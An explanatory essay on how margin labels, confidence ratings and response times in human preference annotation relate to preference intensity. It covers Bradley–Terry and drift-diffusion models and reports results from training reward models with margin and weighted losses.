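# Preference-margin labels, confidence ratings and response latency as measures of preference intensity

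## What can a strong preference mean?

Preference intensity is how much more a person values one option than another. It matters in training AI language models because developers rely partly on comparisons, in which a person called an annotator reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should verify the name. The annotator chose the second answer, and a basic dataset records only that choice, not how strong the preference was.

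Annotation can record more than the annotator's choice. Many interfaces offer graded options, and the grade is a margin label. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as the survey, shows a typical five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that has no tie because its number of steps is even. Annotators can also state how confident they are in their choice. And the software can log response latency, the time between when the options appear and when the annotator chooses, with no extra work for anybody.

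A strong preference can mean a large difference in utility between two options. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) defines strength this way and treats stated strength, response time and agreement among annotators as noisy proxies for it. Knowing the size of the difference helps with decisions under risk. Suppose an AI system must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The right choice depends on how much people prefer good outcomes to mediocre ones, not just on whether they do. Strength also helps predict preferences between options that nobody has compared. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

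### How comparisons become scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of using comparisons, has three steps in Lambert's outline. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives an answer to a question a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, but it uses the same formula for turning scores into choices.

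That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change the probability. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, one gives about 73%, two gives 88% and three gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers search for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. Lambert notes that even when annotators have supplied margin labels, developers commonly discard them and keep only "chosen" and "rejected", though some methods use the labels to train for a wider score gap when a pair is marked "much better".

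So a score difference in this model restates a choice frequency. If annotators pick A over B 88 times in 100, A scores two points higher. Concluding that A is much better than B requires the further assumption that people choose more consistently as the difference in value grows. This is often reasonable, since people do waver between near-equals, but consistency has other causes too.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a counterexample with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same score difference, although correcting the medical advice is worth far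 more.

Noise also makes it hard to infer the strength of a preference from choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a version of the model in which some questions produce noisier judgments than others. The probability of choosing A then depends on the score difference divided by the question's noise level. A difference of one with a noise level of 0.5 and a difference of four with a noise level of two both give a ratio of two, and so an 88% chance of choosing A. The two cases can't be told apart from yes-or-no choices, however many are collected, because multiplying the difference and the noise by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. The same problem arises when annotators differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a number for each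 annotator's reliability. In these models, a careful annotator with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with intense preferences.

All of this assumes that the frequencies are known, which they usually are not. Preference datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum point out. A single choice of A could come from someone who would pick A 51% of the time or from someone who would always pick it. Reward models still assign different gaps to different pairs, but they do so by generalizing from other comparisons with similar features. Even when several annotators judge the same pair, a 75% vote for A might come from people who all lean slightly towards A, or from a firm majority and an equally firm minority.

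In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask when Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce people's choice probabilities. This requires the odds to multiply, so if people favour A over B by three to one, and B over C by three to one, they must favour A over C by nine to one. If they favour A over C by only three to one, no set of scores fits, and training settles on the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest on average, with the most weight on the pairs that appear most often in the data. The gaps between these scores are a compromise across pairs, and it would be a mistake to read any one of them as the intensity of a particular preference.

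Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while a rival wins two other questions by 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall. To measure what binary choices leave out, they collected more than 25,000 judgments from annotators of how much they would pay for the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with about 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. Some of that advantage may come from the units, since only the first model had learned from money figures. The payments were also hypothetical, though the theorem does not depend on this experiment.

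Grades can also hurt, depending on what they are used for. According to *When Less Is More* (2025), reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can significantly improve the recovery of a true ranking. This is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum, because a developer who only needs the order of the options may do better without grades, while one who has to trade a gain on one question against a loss on another needs to know how large each is.

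### Five things "strong" can mean

Utility difference is only one reading of a strong preference. At least five are in play when people talk about these signals:

- A large difference in value. By the annotator's own standards, one answer is much better than the other. This is preference intensity.
- Certainty about the direction. The annotator is sure which answer is better, whether by a little or a lot.
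- Conviction. The annotator feels firm in the judgment, whatever the cause of that feeling.
- A high chance of repeating the choice. Shown the same pair again, the annotator would pick the same answer.
- Reflective survival. The judgment would remain unchanged after the annotator had examined the relevant reasons, facts and alternatives.

These senses often go together, which is why one word serves for all of them, but in ordinary cases a preference can be strong in one sense and weak in another. With the spelling error, an annotator can be entirely certain that A is slightly better. She would choose A again next week, and it is hard to think of an argument that would change her mind. Her preference is strong in most senses, even though the difference in value is tiny. She can therefore mark "slightly better" and report 100% confidence without contradicting herself.

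A rater can also be sure that two answers differ greatly in value but not know which is better. If two answers recommend doses of a medicine, one ten times the other, a layperson may see that one of them must be dangerous and have no idea which. A five-point scale has no good option for this judgment, because "about the same" implies that little is at stake and "slightly better" records doubt about the direction as a small difference in value.

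Certainty and conviction are closely related, and a confidence rating may well blend them. Certainty is a person's estimate of the chance that they are right. Conviction is a feeling of firmness, which can come from certainty but also from loyalty, anger or the fluent prose of one of the answers. A person can therefore hold a political judgment very firmly and, when asked for odds, concede a fair chance that it is mistaken.

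A preference can be held with conviction and still not survive reflection, as in the example of the South African president. An annotator who believes that Zuma still holds the office may feel strongly that the short answer is better, since it looks correct and wastes no words. She would click "much better" quickly, and do the same a week later, but learning that Ramaphosa has replaced him would overturn her judgment. A preference can also survive reflection without being held with conviction. Someone might hesitate between a gentle and a blunt reply to a grieving user, pick the gentle one, hear out the case for bluntness, and keep his choice without feeling any surer than before.

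Repetition is the easiest of the five to measure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then judge them again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers then kept only the "much better" comparisons for testing models, reasoning that these were more consistent. Using a margin label as a guide to repeatability is sensible, but a gap of 15 percentage points across 75 comparisons from ten people could easily be chance. The study also gave participants no new facts or arguments between the two rounds, so its procedure could not have revealed the mistake of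 the annotator who was wrong about Zuma.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not express genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, with legitimate considerations weighing differently from one occasion to the next. But the same 75% could reflect the order or wording of the options, and the usual choice models do not separate these cases. Even consistent answers can measure the wrong thing, as when an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" but the developer meant something else.

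### Two hypotheses about the signals

Margin labels, confidence ratings and latencies are all easy to collect, and each could carry information about any of the five. It is hardest to establish whether they carry information about reflective survival, which requires distinguishing between two hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that these signals measure only conviction. Annotators click "much better", report high confidence or answer quickly when they feel sure, but this feeling doesn't predict what they would conclude after examining the relevant reasons and facts. If this is right, people who did examine them would revise their strongly marked judgments about as often as their weakly marked ones. Strongly marked judgments could still often persist, meaning that they stay unchanged for whatever reason. A person who feels sure may give the same answer next week out of habit, or dismiss a counterargument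 without considering it.

The other hypothesis is that the signals also predict reflective survival, meaning that people who examine the case against their choice are more likely to keep the judgments they marked strongly. This could be true without annotators having any special insight into their future opinions, because some comparisons are easy, and on those an annotator is likely to feel sure, choose fast and have nothing to revise later. The prediction could also hold for factual mistakes but not for contested values, or for margin labels but not for latency. Philosophers disagree about what adequate reflection involves, but any test needs at least some record that the person considered the reasons against their choice.

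Asking the same question twice cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, because both predict that firm judgments will tend to recur. Which hypothesis is correct matters when a developer gives extra weight to strongly marked comparisons in training. If the signals predict which judgments would survive reflection, the extra weight moves the reward model towards people's considered judgments. If they measure only conviction, the extra weight goes just as readily to confident mistakes, such as an annotator's certainty that Zuma is still president.

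## What does a “much better” label record, and does training on it help?

The meaning of a margin label depends on the instructions given to annotators, which differ between datasets. Some developers explain when to use each grade. Others only name the grades and leave annotators to decide how large a difference counts as "much".

### Scales and instructions

In Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), annotators picked one of two responses, with no option to declare a tie, and then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The report's description of the procedure doesn't define these grades. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way and mixed them with older public collections, including 176,625 comparisons from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020).

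Meta's lowest grade combines two different judgments, that the answers are almost equally good and that the annotator can't tell which is better. A layperson who can't tell which dose of a medicine is dangerous would have to choose this grade, even though the difference matters a great deal.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, replaced this grade with "marginally better". Annotators had to grade how much more they preferred the chosen response, which is close to asking directly about preference intensity. The report still didn't define the boundaries between the grades.

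Researchers at the chip company Nvidia published their criteria. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave annotators three grades in each direction and a seventh option, "neither response is valid", for pairs too bad to rank. They left out a tie to discourage fence-sitting. Their guidelines define the grades as follows:

- "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal taste. The two responses must be equal in correctness and in how well they follow instructions.
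- "Better" is for a response that is clearly better when the other is still appropriate. It also covers a misleading response set against one that is simply wrong.
- "Much better" is for a significant difference. One response is correct and the other isn't, or only one follows the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability.

The newest of these datasets, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same seven options and bases its guidelines on the earlier ones. It contains 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, has a coarser scale that does include a tie, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

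| Dataset | Grades for the preferred response | Alternative to a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better/unsure | None |
| Llama 3 | Significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | Much better, better, slightly better | Neither response is valid |
| MultiPref | Significantly better, slightly better | Tie |

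Under Nvidia's definitions, the grade depends on the kind of fault in the worse response, so the pair with the spelling error would get "slightly better" and the pair with the dangerous medical advice "much better". But the top grade covers errors that differ widely in severity. A wrong date in a trivia answer and a wrong dose of a medicine both make a response incorrect, so an annotator who follows the rules will mark "much better" in both cases, although the second error matters far more.

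Confident factual mistakes also get the top grade under these rules. The annotator who was wrong about Zuma thinks one answer is correct and the other incorrect, and under the guidelines she should mark that difference "much better". She is also supposed to search the internet when she is unsure, but here she is sure. Many real differences in correctness get the same grade, and further checking would confirm those.

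A "slightly better" label, the lowest on the scale, may express no preference at all. When two responses seem tied in every other respect, the guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter one, so an annotator may choose this label only to follow the tie-breaking rule.

Some evidence suggests that Nvidia's grades follow perceived differences in quality. Before comparing the two responses, annotators rated each one separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The difference between these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the final grade, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences had a helpfulness difference of three or four points. But the same annotators gave the ratings and the grade in one sitting, so the correlation shows that they used the two scales consistently, not that either scale measures what they would value on another day.

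### From individual grades to a training label

The label used in training usually combines several people's grades. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five grades, kept the three most similar, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If one annotator marks "much better" (3) and two mark "slightly better" (1), the mean is 1.67 and the pair is labelled "better" (2), a grade that none of them chose. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the mean rounds to zero. The final label therefore reflects both how strongly the annotators prefer a response and how much they agree.

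Graders often disagreed before this processing. The raw grades scored 0.489 on a measure of agreement where zero is chance, one is perfect, and large differences are penalized more than small ones. The researchers then removed outlying grades, dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest grades still spanned more than two points, and excluded the 22% that rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878. Much of this increase follows automatically from deleting disagreement, so it is weak evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate.

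Groups of annotators also use the scale differently. In the newer dataset, grades for general, scientific and coding questions cluster around "better" in each direction, while those for multilingual questions cluster around zero. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the others, may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. But Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multilingual questions were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of user conversations. But the coding questions came from ShareGPT too, and their grades don't cluster around zero. Neither explanation alone fits every group, though Scale AI's training could have changed between projects.

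If one group says "better" where another would say "slightly better", a training method that uses the grades in pooled data will give the first group more influence for no good reason. The mix of grades also shifted as Meta's models improved. Annotators marked fewer pairs "significantly better" and more pairs "negligibly better/ unsure", as one would expect if the grades track real differences between the responses.

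### Two ways to train on a grade

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when its scores fit the annotators' choices badly. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let σ be the logistic function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a score gap into a probability. The ordinary loss for one comparison is −log σ(Δ). It falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Grades can enter this formula in two places:

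Margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Weighted loss = −w log σ(Δ)

In the margin loss, a stronger grade gets a larger margin m, which is subtracted from the score gap before the loss is computed. In the weighted loss, a stronger grade gets a larger weight w, which multiplies the loss.

Suppose the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, with a gap of Δ = 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31. With margins of 0, 1 and 3, the margin loss is 0.31, 0.69 and 2.13. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, the weighted loss is 0.31, 0.94 and 3.13. Both methods increase the loss on a strongly marked pair, but the increase varies with the gap in different ways.

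The slope of the loss determines how strongly a comparison changes the model's scores. At a score gap of Δ = 1, the slope of the ordinary loss has a size of 0.27. A margin of 3 raises it to 0.88 and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.81, so the two have similar effects here. At Δ = 5, the slope is still 0.12 with the margin but only 0.02 with the weight, so the margin loss keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly, while the weighted loss has almost stopped doing so.

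The reverse happens when the model disagrees with the annotator. At Δ = −3, the margin loss has a gradient of almost 1 in size, its maximum for any margin, while the weighted loss has a gradient of 2.86. With weights of 3 and 1, a mistaken "much better" label can therefore produce a gradient up to three times as large as a mistaken "slightly better" one under the weighted loss.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced this weighted loss for reward models, argue that it is likely to be more robust to annotation errors. They reason that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so giving strong preferences more weight increases the influence of cleaner labels. This is plausible for careless clicks and near-ties, but less so for confident mistakes, which are rarer yet get the largest weight.

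The two methods also give different results when annotators disagree. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A, 25% prefer B, and all of them mark "much better". The ordinary loss is lowest when A scores 1.1 points higher than B, which corresponds to a 75% preference for A in the Bradley–Terry model. Giving every comparison a weight of 3 doesn't change this difference. A margin of 3 on every comparison raises it to about 3.7 points, which the Bradley–Terry formula would translate into a 98% preference, so the score difference no longer reflects how often annotators chose A.

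Suppose annotators are evenly split, but those who prefer A mark "much better" and those who prefer B mark "slightly better". Training with the ordinary loss would give the two responses equal scores. With weights of 3 and 1, A ends up 1.1 points ahead, the same as if A had received three votes for every one for B. With margins of 3 and 1, A ends up one point ahead. In both cases, the developer has decided that intensity should count in a split vote, and that one person's "much" is comparable with another's "slightly".

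Training with a margin assumes that the grade is a distance on the reward model's scale. Setting margins of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" means treating the steps between grades as equal, and "much better" as a difference of at least three points on every topic. That only makes sense if the label records preference intensity. If an annotator marked "much better" because she was certain about a spelling error, the margin will exaggerate the error's importance.

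Using the grade as a weight makes it a measure of how important it is to get a comparison right. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number has much the same effect as changing the size of the training steps. A developer could justify a large weight on the grounds that the difference in value is large, so a mistake would be serious, or that the annotator was certain, so the label is probably correct. Weighting is therefore easier to defend when the meaning of the label is unclear, but we would learn less from its success about what the label measures.

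### Results from training

Meta tested the margin loss on its helpfulness reward model with two sets of margins. It measured accuracy as the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the model scored the annotator's choice higher.

| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
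| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is about half a percentage point, and most of the benefit is on pairs marked "significantly better". These figures come without error bars. *Llama 2* also reports that margins pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting them into a high group and a low group, as expected from the slopes above. This could cause trouble later, since the algorithms that adjust the language model can be sensitive to the distribution of scores.

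Accuracy in the table varies much more between grades than between margin settings. Even without a margin, the reward model's accuracy falls from 79.1% on the strongest grade to 54.5% on the weakest, which is barely better than guessing. Annotators also agreed with each other more on strongly marked pairs. This is evidence that the grade reflects more than how strongly an annotator feels, because a purely private feeling wouldn't make her choice easier for a model or other people to predict. The evidence doesn't rule out shared mistakes, which would also be easy to predict.

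Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but published no figures comparing results with and without it. One explanation is that with enough comparisons, a reward model can learn from the choices alone which responses differ greatly in quality, though this would fail in cases like the spelling error.

The grades themselves stayed in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training the reward model and running direct preference optimization only on pairs that annotators marked "significantly better" or "better". This amounts to a crude weighting of the loss, with one for the two stronger grades and zero for the others. This filtering removes many noisy labels, but also every slight preference that an annotator held for a good reason.

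The most direct comparison of losses comes from Nvidia. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 6,800 graded pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. The margin loss was 4.1 points better than the ordinary loss on safety questions but 3.1 points worse on reasoning. When the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary, margin and weighted losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The starting model had already scored 93.0, so only the weighted loss improved on it.

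An advantage of about one point is hard to interpret. For each loss, the researchers tried several learning rates, saved versions of the model, and reported the version that scored best on RewardBench itself. In the later paper on HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for strong reward models, partly because the best ones exceed 95% and partly because formatting can reveal which response is correct. In its mathematics questions, for example, correct and incorrect responses present the final answer in different formats.

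The advantage nearly disappeared when Nvidia's researchers trained language models directly on the comparisons. They used the corresponding three versions of direct preference optimization and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another AI model compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The ordinary version won 40.4% of the time, the margin version 41.1% and the weighted version 41.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a similar benchmark with harder questions, all three scored between 52.6 and 52.9.

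### Margins without human grades

If margins help because they carry information about preference intensity, their source should matter. Several methods set margins without human grades. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the cost of human annotation, and reports better accuracy and results on later tasks. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains several reward models and sets each pair's margin to the average gap between the scores they give its two responses, according to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025).

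These margins come from the same choices the reward model already learns from. A large average gap means that the pair is easy for several models, trained on many comparisons, to rank. That can help find doubtful labels, but an easy pair need not be an important one, as the argument about the spelling error showed. Gains from such margins are therefore not evidence that a person's "much better" measures intensity.

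A fixed margin is a useful control because it adds a margin to the loss without adding information about individual pairs. Chittepu and colleagues included one when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI models rather than people score the responses. They compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary direct preference optimization, using a separate reward model to judge which gave better responses. The model trained with a fixed margin of one won 54.9% of the time. With margins equal to the difference between the two responses' scores, the model won 61.3%, with an uncertainty of about one point, so information about the size of the difference helped. The model trained with the weighted loss won 53.7%, less than with score-based margins, which is the reverse of the order Nvidia found on RewardBench.

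However, the judge had learned from UltraFeedback's scores, so it would tend to score a model higher for reproducing them. The experiment shows that margins can pass on information about preference strength when that information exists, but not whether human grades contain it.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues designed their own method to avoid grades altogether. An annotator looks at two comparisons, say A over B and C over D, and says which preference is stronger. The comparisons may concern different questions. If the first is stronger, the scores should satisfy

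r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

This method asks annotators which of two differences in quality is larger, so they don't have to decide how much better counts as "much better". It draws on MACBETH, a decision-analysis technique that builds numerical value scales from people's comparisons of differences. Two annotators who rank the differences in the same order could give identical answers, even if one constantly says "much better" and the other never does.

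During training, the model's current gap for the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair. Suppose the model puts A ahead of B, the stronger pair, by 1 and C ahead of D, the weaker pair, by 0.8. The loss for the stronger pair is then −log σ(1 − 0.8), or about 0.60, instead of the ordinary 0.31, so training pushes A and B further apart. The method treats the 0.8 as fixed during this step because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker pair's gap. It also caps the margin to keep training stable.

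They built pairs of comparisons in two ways. Random matching makes strong preferences appear more often as the stronger member of a pair, so training concentrates on them. Equal representation makes every comparison appear as the stronger member equally often. With labels from UltraFeedback's scores, random matching produced the best responses, which won 62.4% of the time against ordinary training, only slightly above the 61.3% for margins taken directly from the scores. Equal representation predicted held-out choices much better, with 80.0% accuracy against about 72% for the closest alternatives, but its responses won only 57.8% of the time. It gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones.

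As in Whitfill and Slocum's example, a method can get more comparisons right while getting worse at the ones that matter most.

The researchers then tried a more realistic version with 5,000 comparisons, in which GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial language model, labelled which preference was stronger. Random matching won 62.2% of the time against ordinary training, compared with 56.9% for margins from the scores. On AlpacaEval, the two methods were closer, at 11.1% and 10.4%, with uncertainties of more than one point. On RewardBench, all the methods scored between 73.0 and 73.8.

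No people made these judgments, so the claim that humans find comparing preferences easier than grading them is untested. It may well be true for two short answers on one topic. With four long answers to two unrelated questions, an annotator has much more to read and may rely on how sure she feels, which would bring back the ambiguity the method was meant to remove. Kaufmann and colleagues do test people's stated preference strength as a training signal, alongside response time.

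Margin labels also don't record how good either response is. "Much better" could describe an excellent answer next to a decent one, or a poor answer next to a useless one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of good, normal or bad quality for individual responses. With a 32-billion-parameter model, these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.9%. The gain is small, but absolute quality, which a comparison can't show, is also useful for deciding whether to show a user either answer.

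### When strong preferences conflict

All these methods become harder to justify when annotators hold strong preferences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been released only in combined form. In about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

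The two datasets are not quite comparable. MultiPref's annotators stated how strong their preferences were, whereas for HelpSteer2 the researchers inferred strength from separate five-point ratings. They counted a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant, so an annotator who never used the ends of the scale would seem to have fewer significant preferences.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and allowed more than one cause per pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear requests played a part in 20% and 22%, respectively, and errors in a response, or differences in how annotators noticed and judged them, in 14% and 24%. The samples are small and the categories are the researchers' own, but most of these disagreements don't look like the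 result of careless annotation.

Combining labels hides disagreement between annotators. Nvidia's processing would discard a pair with widely spread grades, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something important. A majority vote would keep the pair but lose the minority's preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings that had been combined across annotators. Its scores for the two responses differed by nearly as much when annotators had significant preferences on both sides (1.34 on average) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57). When they agreed on a tie, the average difference was 0.86.

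Training on individual grades would keep the conflict in the data, but a single score per response can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. If equal numbers of people strongly prefer each response, weights or margins of the same size cancel, and the two responses end up with equal scores. Two responses that nobody can tell apart also get equal scores.

When two annotators give opposite "significantly better" labels, the labels also don't show whether each judgment would survive reflection. If one annotator strongly prefers a 50-word answer and the other a 350-word answer, each could hear the other's reasons and keep their own judgment, because they want different things from the answer. But if they disagree because one of them missed a factual error, learning of the error should change that person's mind.

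## What does the time taken to choose reveal?

A margin label depends on what an annotator takes "much better" to mean. Response latency avoids this problem because the annotator doesn't have to grade anything. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so a quick choice could be a sign of a strong preference, but it could also mean that the answers were short or the annotator read carelessly.

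### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model explains why strong preferences should produce quick choices. It treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. Suppose a person is choosing between two snacks, A and B. The evidence starts at zero, between boundaries at +a and −a. It drifts at an average rate v, upwards if she likes A more and downwards if she likes B more, while random noise pushes it both ways. She chooses A if the evidence reaches +a first and B if it reaches −a first.

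In the version that researchers use for preferences, v is the difference in value between the two options, so its size is the preference intensity. The boundary a measures caution, because a person with distant boundaries needs more evidence before she chooses. If the noise has a variance of one unit per second, the model gives

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

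The function tanh rises from zero towards one as its input grows. The probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B is tanh(av). When v is zero, the mean time is a².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same kind of prediction about choices and adds a prediction about time. Some worked values show what the addition is worth:

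| Drift v | Boundary a | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time (seconds) | 2av | v/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.36 | 3 | 0.67 |

With the boundary at 1, raising the drift from 2 to 3 moves the choice probability only from 0.982 to 0.998, a change that would take hundreds of repeated choices to notice. The mean time to choose falls by nearly a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 seconds, which is much easier to see. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The skips all look alike, but a customer who dislikes a product will tend to skip it faster than one who is nearly tempted.

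Choices and times can also be combined into a single estimate. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Every decision ends at +a or −a, so the average evidence at the moment of choice is a times the mean signed choice. It is also v times the mean decision time, because the noise averages out. Setting the two equal gives

Mean signed choice / mean decision time = v/a

This ratio doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so it can help distinguish strengths of preference that choices alone can't. Suppose a person with a boundary of 1 faces two questions. The drift and noise variance are both 1 on the first question and both 2 on the second. She picks the better answer 88% of the time on both, so her choices make the preferences look equally strong. But she takes an average of 0.76 seconds on the first question and 0.38 on the second, so the ratio is correctly twice as large for the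 second. This works only if she keeps the same boundary for both questions.

### Slow or cautious?

In the last row of the table, the drift is 1, as in the first row, but the boundary has risen from 1 to 1.5. The person now takes 1.36 seconds instead of 0.76, and picks A 95% of the time instead of 88%. She likes A as much as before, but is more cautious, which makes her slower and more consistent.

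Greater caution makes her preference look stronger when it is estimated from her choices alone, since 2av rises from 2 to 3, but weaker when it is estimated from the ratio, since v/a falls from 1 to 0.67. Multiplying the two estimates cancels the boundary and gives 2v², from which the drift can be recovered. However, this requires a good estimate of the choice probability, and when someone picks A ten times out of ten, we can't tell whether the true probability is 98% or 99.8%. Li and colleagues tried an estimator of this kind, and it performed less consistently than the simple ratio.

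People differ a lot in caution. When Li and colleagues fitted the model to 42 people choosing between gambles on food, the boundaries ranged from about 0.72 to 2.47. At a drift of 1, the least cautious person would take 0.44 seconds on average and choose their preferred option 81% of the time, while the most cautious would take 2.43 seconds and choose it 99% of the time. A developer who pooled their response times would conclude that the less cautious person cared far more, though the difference in value is the same for both.

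Response times also include non-decision time, the time a person spends taking in the options before weighing them. In the same group, it ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds. Someone who is slow at this stage will seem to have weak preferences about everything unless the developer subtracts this time. Li and colleagues warn that systems built on response times could be biased against people who respond slowly.

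Comparing each person only with herself removes stable differences in speed and caution, but her boundary can change between questions. An annotator may take more care over medical advice than over a joke because the stakes seem higher. She would then be slowest on some of the comparisons where the difference in value is largest, and ranking her preferences by response time would make those look weak.

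### Recovering preferences without the full model

The ratio's accuracy depends on the model behind it. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) study what response times reveal under weaker assumptions. They allow the difference in value that a person feels between options to vary in any pattern from one occasion to the next. They assume that a larger felt difference produces a faster choice, and they define the person's preference by the average difference.

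The option a person chooses more often may not be the one she prefers on average. Suppose A feels better by one unit on 60% of occasions, and B feels better by four units on the other 40%. She usually chooses A, but B is better by one unit on average. We can detect this from her response times, because she chooses B faster than she chooses A.

The condition compares how often the person has chosen A with how often she has chosen B by each possible deadline. If A is ahead at every deadline, the average difference must favour A, whatever the pattern of the noise. In the example, B is ahead at early deadlines, so the 60% majority for A doesn't settle which option she prefers.

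Data from the basic drift-diffusion model always meet this condition because choices of A and choices of B have the same distribution of decision times, so the more frequent choice overall is also the more frequent one by any deadline. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared.

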